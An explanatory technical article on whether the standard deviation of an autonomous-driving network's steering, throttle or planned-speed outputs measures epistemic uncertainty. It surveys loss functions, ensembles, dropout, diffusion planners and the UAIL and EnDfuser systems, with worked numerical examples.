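# The standard deviation of a driving network's outputs as an uncertainty signal, compared with estimates of epistemic uncertainty

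## Driving networks and the two kinds of uncertainty

A driving policy is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data into steering and throttle, or into a short planned path from which a controller computes them. Some policies give a range of outputs for the same input, either because the network outputs a probability distribution or because engineers run several networks, or one network several times. The standard deviation of these outputs is easy to compute and comes in familiar units, such as degrees of steering angle, and engineers often read it as a measure of the policy's uncertainty. That reading is sometimes right, but a large standard deviation can mean either that the training data contained nothing like the scene or that good drivers act differently in it, and the standard deviation alone does not distinguish the two. Researchers have developed other estimates intended to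 measure only the network's lack of knowledge.

### Inputs, outputs and training

A survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, lists the possible inputs to a driving network: camera images, LiDAR (laser range measurements), radar, the car's own motion, detailed maps, route commands and natural language. The outputs can be steering and throttle commands, waypoints (positions the car should reach at set times), whole trajectories or probability distributions over trajectories. Early systems mapped a camera image directly to a steering command. Most researchers now prefer trajectories, largely because engineers can check a trajectory against obstacles and road edges before the car follows it.

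The planner in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) plans paths of eight waypoints, a quarter of a second apart. Its controller calculates the desired speed from the distance between two early waypoints and the heading from the direction of a later one, then converts both into acceleration, braking and steering commands. Differences among the planned paths therefore produce differences in speed and heading, and the paper uses the variance of the speed as its main uncertainty signal.

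Most driving policies learn by imitation, also called behaviour cloning. Engineers record an expert driving and train the network to reproduce the expert's action at each recorded moment. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, gives a small, complete example in a driving simulator. The network takes in the last quarter of a second of camera images, LiDAR, speed and lane positions. Twenty times a second, it outputs throttle and brake on a scale from 0 to 1 and steering on a scale from −1 to 1. It was trained on about 3.3 hours of driving to minimise the gap between its outputs and the expert's, and its average steering error on held-out moments was about 0.013. That error was measured only in situations the expert got into. When the network drives, a small error puts the car in a slightly different position, where the expert never demonstrated what to do, and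 the next error may be larger. In the worst case, the network's total shortfall in performance relative to the expert grows with the square of the number of decisions, and this network makes 1,200 a minute. A common remedy, DAgger, lets the network drive and has the expert supply the right action for the states it reaches.

In reinforcement learning, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward at each step instead of being shown the right action. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Unlike imitation from recorded logs, this exposes the policy to the consequences of its own errors during training. However, it often needs billions of simulated steps, and behaviour cloning remains the dominant method, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026).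 Some teams use both methods in turn. The system in *AXE* (2026) first imitates real driving logs and then trains in a simulator, where a collision or a departure from the road ends the attempt. Policies from reinforcement learning usually output controls directly, while imitation-trained ones now mostly output paths, so the outputs whose spread can be measured are different.

Neither recipe produces an uncertainty estimate on its own, so anyone who wants one has to add a method for computing it. Kieto's training loss, for example, trains the network to output a single value per control, and nothing in the loss trains it to represent a spread.

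### What people want the number for

According to *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), driving researchers have used predicted uncertainty mainly to predict crashes, to detect or adapt to conditions that differ from those in training, and to balance the parts of a training loss. People who would rely on predicted uncertainty in or around a car have other purposes as well, not all of which require the same quantity.

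An uncertainty signal can be used to warn the driver. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes an alarm that sounds when the car cannot determine what to do and the passenger must take control. The cause of the uncertainty hardly matters for this purpose, because the driver should look at the road whether the trouble comes from glare on the lens or from a junction unlike any in the training data. The signal only has to rise before a failure and stay low the rest of the time.

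Deciding when to hand over control requires more than the spread of the outputs, because a handover helps only if the human or the backup system would do better than the policy. In thick fog, both may do badly. Where the spread comes from two equally good ways round an obstacle, a handover brings no benefit and causes a few seconds of confusion. The ideal signal would measure the expected harm of leaving the policy in charge, compared with handing over.

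The cause of the uncertainty matters most when engineers choose training data. A fleet of cars records far more than anyone can label, so engineers look for the scenes that would improve the network most, a practice called active learning. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a common rule, which is to select the samples with the highest prediction uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that if the measure mixes noise in the data with gaps in what the network has learned, this rule directs labelling effort to inputs that will stay noisy however much data is added.

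*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives an idea of how much the flaw matters. Its experiment selected a network's training data over 150 rounds, once by total uncertainty and once by epistemic uncertainty alone, and scored the results by log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better. On a problem whose noise varied from input to input, selecting by epistemic uncertainty scored −1.79, against −1.92 for total uncertainty. The gap was wider on a simulated two-dimensional system with more irregular noise, at 1.18 against 0.57. On a third problem, in which each input had two likely answers, the scores were nearly equal (−2.04 and −2.06) because the two measures happened to rise in the same places. These are toy problems, but in driving too, separating epistemic from total uncertainty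 should help only where the two vary differently across inputs.

The last use is to help an observer, such as an engineer, a passenger or someone at the kerb, understand the network's state. A bare number may not help them much. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, a simple face-like symbol for uncertainty raised trust. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars led drivers to take control sooner but trust the automation less. Abstract displays may also hide where the uncertainty comes from, which is often what the observer wants to know. In the virtual-reality experiment of *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 pedestrians met a car that signalled how confident it was about yielding to them. They preferred an explicit display to a hint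 in the car's movement. They also viewed the car more favourably when it displayed higher confidence, so a wrong number on such a display could do real harm.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains however much training data engineers add. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of a wide road. Some good drivers pass it on the left and others on the right, and more recordings would show the same split. Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023), in *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing*, describe the general case, in which the data contain the same input with different outputs, as happens when the expert's strategy is partly random. Sensor noise, such as an over-exposed image, also causes aleatoric uncertainty.

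Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network's lack of knowledge, and more or better data would reduce it. For example, a policy trained only on data from dry roads has no sound basis for choosing a speed on snow, but recordings of competent driving on snow would provide one. Kalaria and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to dominate in their racing car because their expert was a deterministic controller, which always gave the same action in the same state.

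"Better" matters in that definition because more data of the same kind may not help. For example, more dry-road recordings would do little to reduce the policy's uncertainty on snow. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains after any amount of the usual data but disappears after one observation from elsewhere. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities.

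Some cases are hard to classify even with these definitions. For example, a parked van may hide a pedestrian who is about to step out. More training data would teach the network how often people step out from behind parked vans, but it wouldn't tell the network whether someone is behind this one. A higher camera or driving slowly forward a metre might show whether someone is there, so the uncertainty is reducible, though not by training.

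Uncertainty is usually classified relative to a fixed set of inputs. With the present sensors, uncertainty about the pedestrian behind the van counts as aleatoric. According to *JUCAL* (2026), collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty and can increase epistemic uncertainty. A network with an extra camera, for example, has more to learn and so needs more data. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of cars on a motorway. If nobody records their speeds, the distances they cover in a given time look random. Once the speeds are in the data, any remaining uncertainty about their effect is epistemic, and more data can remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) concludes from cases like this that the two labels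 are not absolute, because changing the inputs may turn one kind of uncertainty into the other.

The importance of distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the use. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) acknowledges that they can be hard to tell apart, but considers the distinction not crucial because both feed into the same estimate of risk. That seems right for a warning but wrong for data collection, where the choice between sending out more cars and fitting another sensor depends on the kind of uncertainty.

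### The law of total variance

A standard identity in probability makes the separation precise. Imagine all the networks that would fit the training data about equally well, and call them plausible networks. For an input x, each of them gives a mean prediction μ(x) for the steering angle y, and a variance σ²(x) for the spread around that mean. Then

Var(y|x) = E[σ²(x)] + Var[μ(x)]

where E is the average over the plausible networks and the Var on the right is the variance over them. The left side is the total variance of the prediction.

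The first term on the right, E[σ²(x)], is the average of the variances that the individual networks predict. It represents aleatoric uncertainty and would remain even if we knew which network was correct. The second term, Var[μ(x)], measures only how far apart the networks' mean predictions are. It represents epistemic uncertainty. As data accumulate, fewer networks remain plausible, so their means move closer together and the term shrinks.

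The proof uses the fact that a variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Within one network, the mean of y² is σ²(x) + μ(x)², so across all the networks it is E[σ²(x)] + E[μ(x)²]. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, (E[μ(x)])², gives E[σ²(x)] + Var[μ(x)], because E[μ(x)²] − (E[μ(x)])² is the variance of μ(x). The proof does not assume that the predictions are normally distributed.

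The variance of an angle is in squared degrees, so Depeweg and colleagues also take the square root of the total variance, which gives a standard deviation in degrees. The standard deviations of the two parts do not add up to this total, because it is the square root of the summed variances. The larger part dominates it, so when noise is already large, a modest rise in epistemic uncertainty may barely change the total.

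What produced the spread determines which term an output standard deviation reflects. A single network has only one μ(x), so the second term is always zero, even for unfamiliar inputs. The experiments in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) hold σ² constant, so any change in total variance between inputs comes from the second term. In reinforcement learning, the variance may describe something other than steering. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies the same law to the predicted return, the sum of future rewards, so the variance measures uncertainty about how well the drive will go.

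The identity is exact, but the labels on its terms depend on what one averages over. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) averages over the unseen parts of a situation instead of over networks, and calls the second term epistemic. Under that convention, uncertainty about the pedestrian behind the van is epistemic. If one averages over plausible networks instead, the same uncertainty belongs to the first term, because networks that agree perfectly would all predict the same spread.

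### Two meanings of "model-based"

The word "model" is confusing here because it has two meanings. In one, the model is the driving network itself, and model-based uncertainty is uncertainty about its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. McAllister and colleagues use this meaning when they call epistemic uncertainty "model dependent". Engineers usually estimate this uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same task, or by Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off.

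The other usage, from reinforcement learning and control, refers to a dynamics model, a learned network that predicts the next state of the car and its surroundings from the current state and an action. Guan and colleagues describe this as a change from asking what the expert did to asking what follows from each candidate action. In *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, Hu (2022) trained such a model together with a driving policy from camera images and expert demonstrations.

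Driving networks and a dynamics model can be uncertain in different situations. On black ice, every plausible driving network may output the same gentle steering angle, while a dynamics model trained on dry roads has little basis for predicting where the car will go. At the fallen branch, driving networks may split between left and right, even though a dynamics model predicts both outcomes well. A dynamics model also has both kinds of uncertainty, because other road users are partly unpredictable and gaps in its training data leave its own weights uncertain. Depeweg and colleagues applied the law of total variance to a next-state predictor of this kind.

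### Unfamiliar inputs and a score for the signals

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network was trained on, such as the snowy road for the dry-road policy. The difference is a matter of degree and depends on the training set. A policy can easily encounter such inputs even when the weather stays the same, because its own small errors can carry the car into positions the expert never occupied. It may still be able to drive in unfamiliar conditions, as Kieto's policy did in a simulated town absent from its training data, and it can also fail on an ordinary street.

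Researchers often compare uncertainty signals by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a signal scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, two failures and three successes make six pairs, and a signal that ranks the failure higher in five of them has an AUC of 0.83. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it can compare signals measured on different scales, such as a variance in squared degrees and a disagreement between planned paths. Some studies use the same calculation to test whether a signal ranks out-of-distribution inputs above familiar ones, but this is a different test, and a signal may pass one and fail the other.

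A signal with a high AUC can still produce too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose a threshold catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of successes, which would be good for most signals. If one moment in a thousand ends in failure, the driver hears about 55 false alarms for every correct one.

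## Computing the standard deviation of steering and throttle

To find the standard deviation of n steering angles a₁, …, aₙ, an engineer takes their mean ā and computes

s = √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) )

The standard deviation of throttle is computed the same way. The formula does not specify where the n values come from, and driving research uses several sources. Some networks output a standard deviation directly, usually written σ, without producing a list of values. The table lists five quantities called "standard deviation" and the number of forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) each requires.

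| Quantity | What varies | Forward passes per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted σ | Nothing: the network outputs σ beside the mean | One |
| Exploration σ | The random part of a reinforcement-learning policy's action | One |
| Spread of a generative planner | The random noise from which each path starts | One per path for the planning part, often in a single batch |
| Spread over dropout passes or ensemble members | The active units, or the whole network | One per pass or member |
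| Spread over a time window | The moment, and so the input | One, plus a memory of recent outputs |

### A σ that the network predicts

A driving policy can output two numbers per control, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Squared-error training has no use for the variance, so engineers who want one change the loss. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) treats the recorded value y, which in driving is the expert's action, as a draw from a normal distribution with the predicted mean and variance. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability density at y. Apart from a constant, this is

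L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

and its usual name is the Gaussian likelihood loss. A larger σ² makes errors cheaper by shrinking the second term, but it also raises the first, so the network cannot escape by predicting a huge variance everywhere. Suppose the squared error in some scene is 4 square degrees. The loss is 2.00 if σ² is 1, 1.19 if σ² is 4, and 1.51 if σ² is 16. The minimum lies at 4, where the predicted variance equals the squared error.

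*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) gives the slope of the loss with respect to the variance σ² as (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴). The slope is negative when σ² is below the squared error (y − μ)² and positive when it is above, so training pushes σ² towards the squared error from either side. Over many recordings of similar scenes, σ² settles at the average squared error.

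Training therefore fits σ to the noise in the drivers' actions. Suppose good drivers entering a certain bend turn the wheel by amounts that scatter by about 3° around a common mean. Nothing in the camera image predicts the scatter, so errors of about 3° remain however long training runs, and σ ends up near 3°. On an empty straight road the drivers barely differ, and σ ends up near zero. Kendall and Gal (2017) point out in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that learning σ requires no noise labels, only the ordinary training labels, which for a driving policy are the expert's actions.

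Kendall and Gal have the network output s = log σ² and write the loss as ½e^(−s)(y − μ)² + ½s. This version never divides by zero, and any value of s gives a positive variance. The 2016 paper instead passes the network's raw output z through log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, and adds a small minimum variance such as 0.000001.

All this assumes that the network has fitted the mean as well as the data allow. If it has not, σ² also includes the error in the mean, even where better training would remove it. The Gaussian loss can prolong the bad fit, because its gradient with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ², so an example with a large predicted variance has little influence on the mean. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a sine curve with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). With squared error, it reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss,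 it still fitted the curve badly after 10 million updates and predicted a large σ where the fit was poor. In a dataset about predicting physical motion, the examples to which their network gave high variance were the most important, because they contained the interactions that were hard to model.

Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the Gaussian loss, while β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would. The best compromise was generally β = 0.5. In a driving network, a large σ at a junction may mean that drivers act differently there or that the network never learned the junction properly.

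The predicted σ carries information on real steering data. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021) trained networks on front-camera images from a public self-driving challenge. A network with one constant variance for all scenes had a test loss of −2.00 (lower is better). Letting the variance depend on the image lowered the loss to −2.76, and using a more flexible distribution than the normal lowered it to −2.91. Learning σ may make steering less accurate, though. In the steering experiments of *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019), a network trained with the Gaussian loss predicted good variances but steered less accurately than one trained with squared error, partly because its architecture also differed.

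Some policies have a σ that was not trained with this loss. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, cloned an expert in a car-racing game by minimising the squared error of the mean, so the expert's actions do not determine the σ of their Gaussian policy. They also trained policies that output a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to a fixed range. Its mean and variance depend on the same two parameters, so training the mean also changes the variance. The spread does not estimate the policy's error in either case, so it is worth checking the training loss before relying on a σ found in a policy's code.

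A predicted distribution need not be normal either. The network in *Learning Steering Bounds for Parallel Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Paull and colleagues, 2018) outputs, in one pass, a probability for each of 15 steering bins, which are narrower near straight ahead. A second program fits a mixture of normal curves to these probabilities, starting with more curves than necessary and dropping the extra ones. In one example, ten curves became three, one for each direction the car could take. Each remaining curve k has a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ, and the system lets a human driver steer anywhere within μₖ ± ωσₖ, where ω is a constant chosen by engineers. The bounds had a mean error of about 2 degrees. Each σₖ describes the tolerance around one action. At a junction, the standard deviation of the whole distribution would be much larger, because it would also include the gap between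 turning left and right.

### The exploration σ of a reinforcement-learning policy

A policy that learns from rewards has to try different actions to learn which ones earn more reward. Usually, the network outputs a mean action, and training samples the actual action from a normal distribution around it. The standard deviation of that distribution, σ, sets how much the policy experiments. According to *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), σ may be an output of the network or a single learned value per control that is the same in every state. A σ of the second kind is identical on an empty road and at a crowded junction, so as a warning signal it would have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

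How training changes σ is clear from a formula in *InsertAnything* (2026), a work on robots that fit parts together. For an action a drawn from the policy, the slope of its log-probability with respect to log σ is

(a − μ)²/σ² − 1

The slope of an action's log-probability with respect to σ is positive if the action lay more than one σ from the mean and negative if it lay closer. Training weights this slope by how much better the action turned out than expected, so σ grows when unusual actions do well and shrinks when actions near the mean do well. The final σ reflects how much experimenting still helped during training, which makes it a poor signal of what the policy does not know.

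The starting value of σ also matters, because engineers choose it. Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a reward for randomness. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses soft actor-critic with a σ that depends on the state, then sets σ to zero when evaluating the policy, since a deterministic policy tends to perform better. An engineer who wants to use σ has to read it before that step.

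Recent driving policies often replace the normal distribution with the Beta distribution, since steering and pedals have physical limits. *CaRL* (2025) does so for steering, throttle and brake, after preliminary experiments in which the normal distribution did much worse. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its standard deviation is

σ = w √( αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)) )

where w is the width of the control's range. *DriveZero* (2026) outputs α and β for the rate at which the front wheels turn, between −0.8 and 0.8 radians per second. It samples from the distribution in training and executes the most likely value in evaluation. With α = β = 2 and with α = β = 20, that value is the same, zero. The standard deviations are 0.36 and 0.12 radians per second. So the policy still supplies a spread for each scene when it drives, although the car's behaviour no longer depends on it.

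### Samples from a generative planner

Many current planners generate paths instead of calculating a single best one. A diffusion planner, for instance, starts from random numbers and removes the noise in a few steps until a plausible path remains, so different random numbers lead to different paths. Guan and colleagues justify this design by explaining that a driver turning across traffic may reasonably wait, creep forward or go, and that a network that regresses to the one logged path averages over these options.

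An engineer can compute an output standard deviation from such a planner by drawing n paths for the same sensor input, converting each into a speed and a heading, and applying the formula for s. If the values are roughly normal, the typical relative error of s is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), so it falls from 32 per cent for 6 paths to 16 per cent for 20 and 6 per cent for 128. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tests how the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 responds to a stationary obstacle, and draws six trajectories per state. Six may be enough to show whether a planner ever brakes, but they would give only a rough standard deviation.

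Each sample takes a chain of denoising steps, so drawing many samples can be too slow for control. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated sampling by training a small extra network to predict the curvature of the log-density around a planned path. The logarithm of a normal density is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its second derivative is −1/σ², so sharper curvature means a smaller standard deviation. One diffusion pass and one run of the extra network therefore give a standard deviation for every time step. The method scored better than a spread computed from 256 samples in all four settings of a pedestrian-forecasting test, with the widest gap at −60.6 against −43.6 (lower is better). They tested it on pedestrians, mazes and a robot arm, but not on a car, and they describe the quantity as aleatoric uncertainty.

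### Dropout passes and ensemble members

The spread can also come from changing the network, as in Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. The procedure for one input is to collect T outputs μ₁, …, μ_T and compute their variance. If each pass also predicts its own σ², Kendall and Gal add the average:

Var(y) ≈ (1/T) Σ μₜ² − ((1/T) Σ μₜ)² + (1/T) Σ σₜ²

The first two terms are the variance of the means, and the last is the average predicted noise, so this is the law of total variance with T passes used to approximate all plausible networks. A network trained with squared error does not predict σₜ², so engineers either omit the last term or replace it with a constant. A constant raises every score equally and does not change which scenes rank highest.

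*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) copied each camera image 128 times, ran the copies through a steering network with dropout on, and used the mean as the steering command and the variance as the uncertainty. This ran in real time as long as all the copies fitted into one batch on the processor, which a car's hardware may not allow. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues note in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* that repeated passes are too slow for many hardware platforms. Their network gives a mean and a variance σ² for steering in one pass, but a term in its loss pulls every σ towards 1, so σ does not estimate the steering error.

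Ensembles usually have far fewer members than dropout has passes, because each member must be trained separately. Petrazzini and Antonelo use five members, each trained from a different random initialization on its own resampled copy of the demonstrations.

### One output over a short time window

If a policy has a single output and its internals are inaccessible, an engineer can still store the last k steering commands and compute their standard deviation. Kieto's policy issues 20 commands a second, so ten commands cover half a second. The idea is that a policy in trouble steers erratically. The calculation takes almost no computing power, and it works on a closed commercial system if the commands are visible.

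The scene changes from one command to the next, and the steering should change with it, so the standard deviation over a window of commands is not strictly the spread for one input. If the commands rise smoothly from 0° to 9° in steps of 1° as the car enters a bend, their standard deviation is 3.0°. If the same number of commands alternate between −1° and 1° on a straight road, it is only 1.05°, although this looks much more like indecision. Subtracting a straight-line trend from the window first reduces the standard deviation of the smooth turn to zero and leaves that of the alternation almost unchanged. However, it also removes any steady drift in the steering that takes the car off the road.

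### Why the measure is common

The standard deviation can be computed without examples of failure. A network that learns to predict crashes needs recordings of crashes, which are rare, expensive and specific to the policy that crashed. All five quantities come from ordinary training data or require no extra data. The standard deviation of steering also has a familiar unit, so an engineer can compare a value of 2° with the steering needed for a lane change. A distance between two internal states of a network has no such everyday meaning.

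The standard deviation is also often already available. A reinforcement-learning policy that outputs a Beta distribution provides it directly, and a diffusion planner needs only a few more samples. Earlier steering networks provided it less often. Hoffmann and Klein observed in *Marginally calibrated response distributions for end-to-end learning in autonomous driving* (2021) that these networks typically gave only point predictions, since full distributions required much more training time or computation. They wanted distributions so that the car could switch to manual control where uncertainty was high and people could see which steering angles the network treated as valid.

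### Combining steering and throttle

A car has at least two controls, but an alarm or a rule for choosing training data usually needs one number. Adding the variances of steering and throttle gives a total that depends on the units. For example, if the steering standard deviation in some scene is 2° and the throttle standard deviation is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the variances are 4 and 0.04. Steering then makes up 99 per cent of the sum, and the throttle could swing between coasting and full power without changing the total much. If steering is measured in radians instead, its standard deviation is 0.035 and its variance is 0.0012, so throttle makes up 97 per cent of the sum.

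The usual fix is to divide each standard deviation by that control's standard deviation over the training data. If those are 8° for steering and 0.25 for throttle (again invented), the scaled values are 2/8 = 0.25 for steering and 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 for throttle. Throttle now has the larger value, and the order no longer depends on the units. The throttle values for this scene vary almost as much as throttle does over the whole dataset, while the steering values vary only a quarter as much as steering does.

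*Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving* (2022) measured how closely three copies of a policy, trained from different random initialisations, agreed on 1,000 examples. It first normalised the actions by their overall mean and variance, because different training methods produced outputs of different sizes, and then took the standard deviation across the copies.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) omits the scaling and defines an ensemble's "doubt" as the square root of the summed squares of two variances, one for the steering-angle command and one for the speed command. Squaring the variances gives the control with the larger numbers even more weight than adding them would. With the invented variances of 4 and 0.04 above, the result is 4.0002.

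Petrazzini and Antonelo put both controls on a scale from −1 to 1, merging throttle and brake into one, which removes most of the problem with units. They then combine them as

u = a₁²Σ₁₁ + 2a₁a₂Σ₁₂ + a₂²Σ₂₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the steering and pedal commands, Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ are the ensemble's variances for them, and Σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is positive if networks that steer further right also accelerate more. Including the covariance is sensible, because drivers do slow down when they steer hard. But the score also depends on the size of the command itself, as they acknowledge. If the car drives straight ahead at full throttle, a₁ is zero and disagreement about steering drops out. If it coasts straight ahead, both commands are zero and so is the score, even if the five networks disagree completely.

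The weakness of scaling by the training data is that the result depends on where the data was recorded. A dataset recorded mostly on motorways has a small steering standard deviation, so the same 2° gives a larger scaled value than it would after training in a city. This might happen to be appropriate, since a steering error does more harm at speed. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so a given spread in the front-wheel angle produces 36 times as much of it at 30 metres per second as at 5. A scale derived from harm would have to include the speed. Where one number is not essential, a separate threshold for each control avoids the need for a common scale.

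### UAIL: standard deviation plus three other measures

*Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) introduces UAIL, a method for collecting driving data. UAIL runs a steering and throttle network 20 times per input with dropout, sorts the outputs for each control into bins, and computes four measures of uncertainty.

- Entropy H is low when most outputs fall into one bin and high when they spread evenly over many.
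- The variation ratio VR is the share of outputs outside the fullest bin.
- SD is the average distance of the outputs from the fullest bin. Despite its label it is not a standard deviation in the usual sense, because it averages plain distances and measures them from the most common value instead of the mean.
- Temporal divergence TD measures how far the distribution of outputs has changed since the previous time step.

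For example, if 12 of the 20 outputs are 0° and 8 are 10°, then H is 0.67, VR is 0.4 and SD is 4°. The score for one control is

U = (TD × H × VR + λ × SD)²

where λ brings the two parts to a similar size. Cui and colleagues multiplied the first three measures because each was noisy alone. One consequence is that the whole product vanishes if any of them is zero. A policy that splits its outputs between two actions in exactly the same way at every step has no temporal divergence, and its score depends on SD only. The total is the steering score plus 0.6 times the throttle score, with the weight chosen by trial. UAIL adds up the total over a short window, and when the sum passes a threshold a human driver takes over and the system records what the human does.

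The test measured whether the total score rises before an infraction, such as a collision or a drive over the kerb. It used a simulated town absent from the training data and routes on which the policy was already known to do badly. The total score separated the moments before infractions from other moments better than the standard deviation of steering alone or throttle alone. This is some evidence against relying on the raw standard deviation, but the total score uses both controls and each alternative used only one, so part of the gain may come from combining steering and throttle. A fairer comparison would have used the standard deviations of both controls, combined with the same weight as in the total score.

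Policies trained on the data collected this way completed 74 per cent of junction tests in the familiar town and 61 per cent in the new one. Policies trained on data with random noise in the steering completed 73 and 51 per cent, and those trained with random switches between human and network completed 58 and 44 per cent. With 20 passes, the system handled only about three frames a second, although the simulator was running on the same computer.

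### EnDfuser: braking when the planned speeds disagree

EnDfuser, a more recent system from *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, uses the plain variance to control the car. It keeps the camera and LiDAR processing of TransFuser++, an existing driving network, but replaces its planner with a diffusion model. It was trained on about 555,000 recorded moments of driving by a rule-based expert that got other vehicles' positions directly from the simulator. For every sensor frame, it generates 128 candidate paths and follows one at random. Despite the word "ensemble" in the title, all 128 paths come from one network with one set of weights, and only their starting noise differs.

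Sampling takes little compute because EnDfuser processes the sensor data once and its planner handles all the paths in one batch, with two denoising steps. On a powerful graphics card, EnDfuser runs at 29 frames a second, compared with 33 for TransFuser++. Reducing the number of paths from 128 to 1 barely changes its speed.

EnDfuser uses the variance of the 128 desired speeds as its uncertainty signal. It also computes a variance for heading but does not use it, for two reasons. The waypoint that sets the heading depends on the spacing between waypoints, and therefore on speed. The simulator also gives the car its route, so the car mostly decides when to go and how fast. Using speed alone avoids the problem of combining controls, but it would be harder to defend on roads where the car has to choose its own way round an obstacle.

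The safety rule sets the desired speed to zero, which makes the car brake, if the variance of the desired speed exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was 0.4 m²/s², a standard deviation of about 0.63 m/s. The rule was tested on two simulator benchmarks, LAV and Longest6. LAV uses two towns absent from the training data. Longest6 uses 36 longer routes with denser traffic, in towns from the training data. Each score is an average over 27 evaluations, nine for each of three trained networks. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and running red lights.

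| | LAV, no rule | LAV, rule | Longest6, no rule | Longest6, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 76.4 | 78.1 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| Route completion (%) | 98.7 | 98.9 | 91.8 | 90.1 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Timeout rate | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The gain of 1.7 points on LAV is small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were 5 points without the rule and 4 with it. Even if all 27 runs were independent, the gain would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. They were not independent, since they came from three trained networks. The threshold of 0.4 was also the one that scored best on the same benchmark. On Longest6, the score fell by 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 6. Vehicle collisions became less frequent there too, but the car ran out of time on more routes. The rule may have a real benefit, but the scores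 alone are not enough to establish it.

A rule that makes a car brake also makes it slower, and slower cars tend to crash less. To check whether that explained the gain, the experimenters switched the rule off and lowered EnDfuser's speed everywhere on LAV by 0.5 or 1.0 kilometres per hour, from an average of about 8. The larger reduction improved the driving score about as much as the rule, which uses a variance computed from 128 paths, but it caused more timeouts. The experimenters concluded that the rule tends to brake at the dangerous moments. The difference in timeouts supports this, but the driving score shows no advantage for the rule.

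The paper reports that the variance exceeds 0.4 in under 0.001 per cent of the frames in a full Longest6 evaluation. An evaluation has about 700,000 frames, so the rule would brake in fewer than seven. Braking in so few frames could hardly prevent several collisions or delay the car enough to miss its time limit. Either the percentage is a mistake, perhaps for a fraction of 0.001 (0.1 per cent), or most of the differences in the table are due to chance.

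To examine what the variance responds to, the paper sorts the 100 moments with the highest variance in one Longest6 evaluation by inspecting the sensor recordings. In 83 of them the car was interacting with other traffic, and in 36 of those 83 it was changing lanes or crossing a junction. The remaining 17 of the 100 had no visible cause. Seven of the 100 involved a collision, and nine more involved unsafe behaviour such as cutting into traffic or stopping for no reason.

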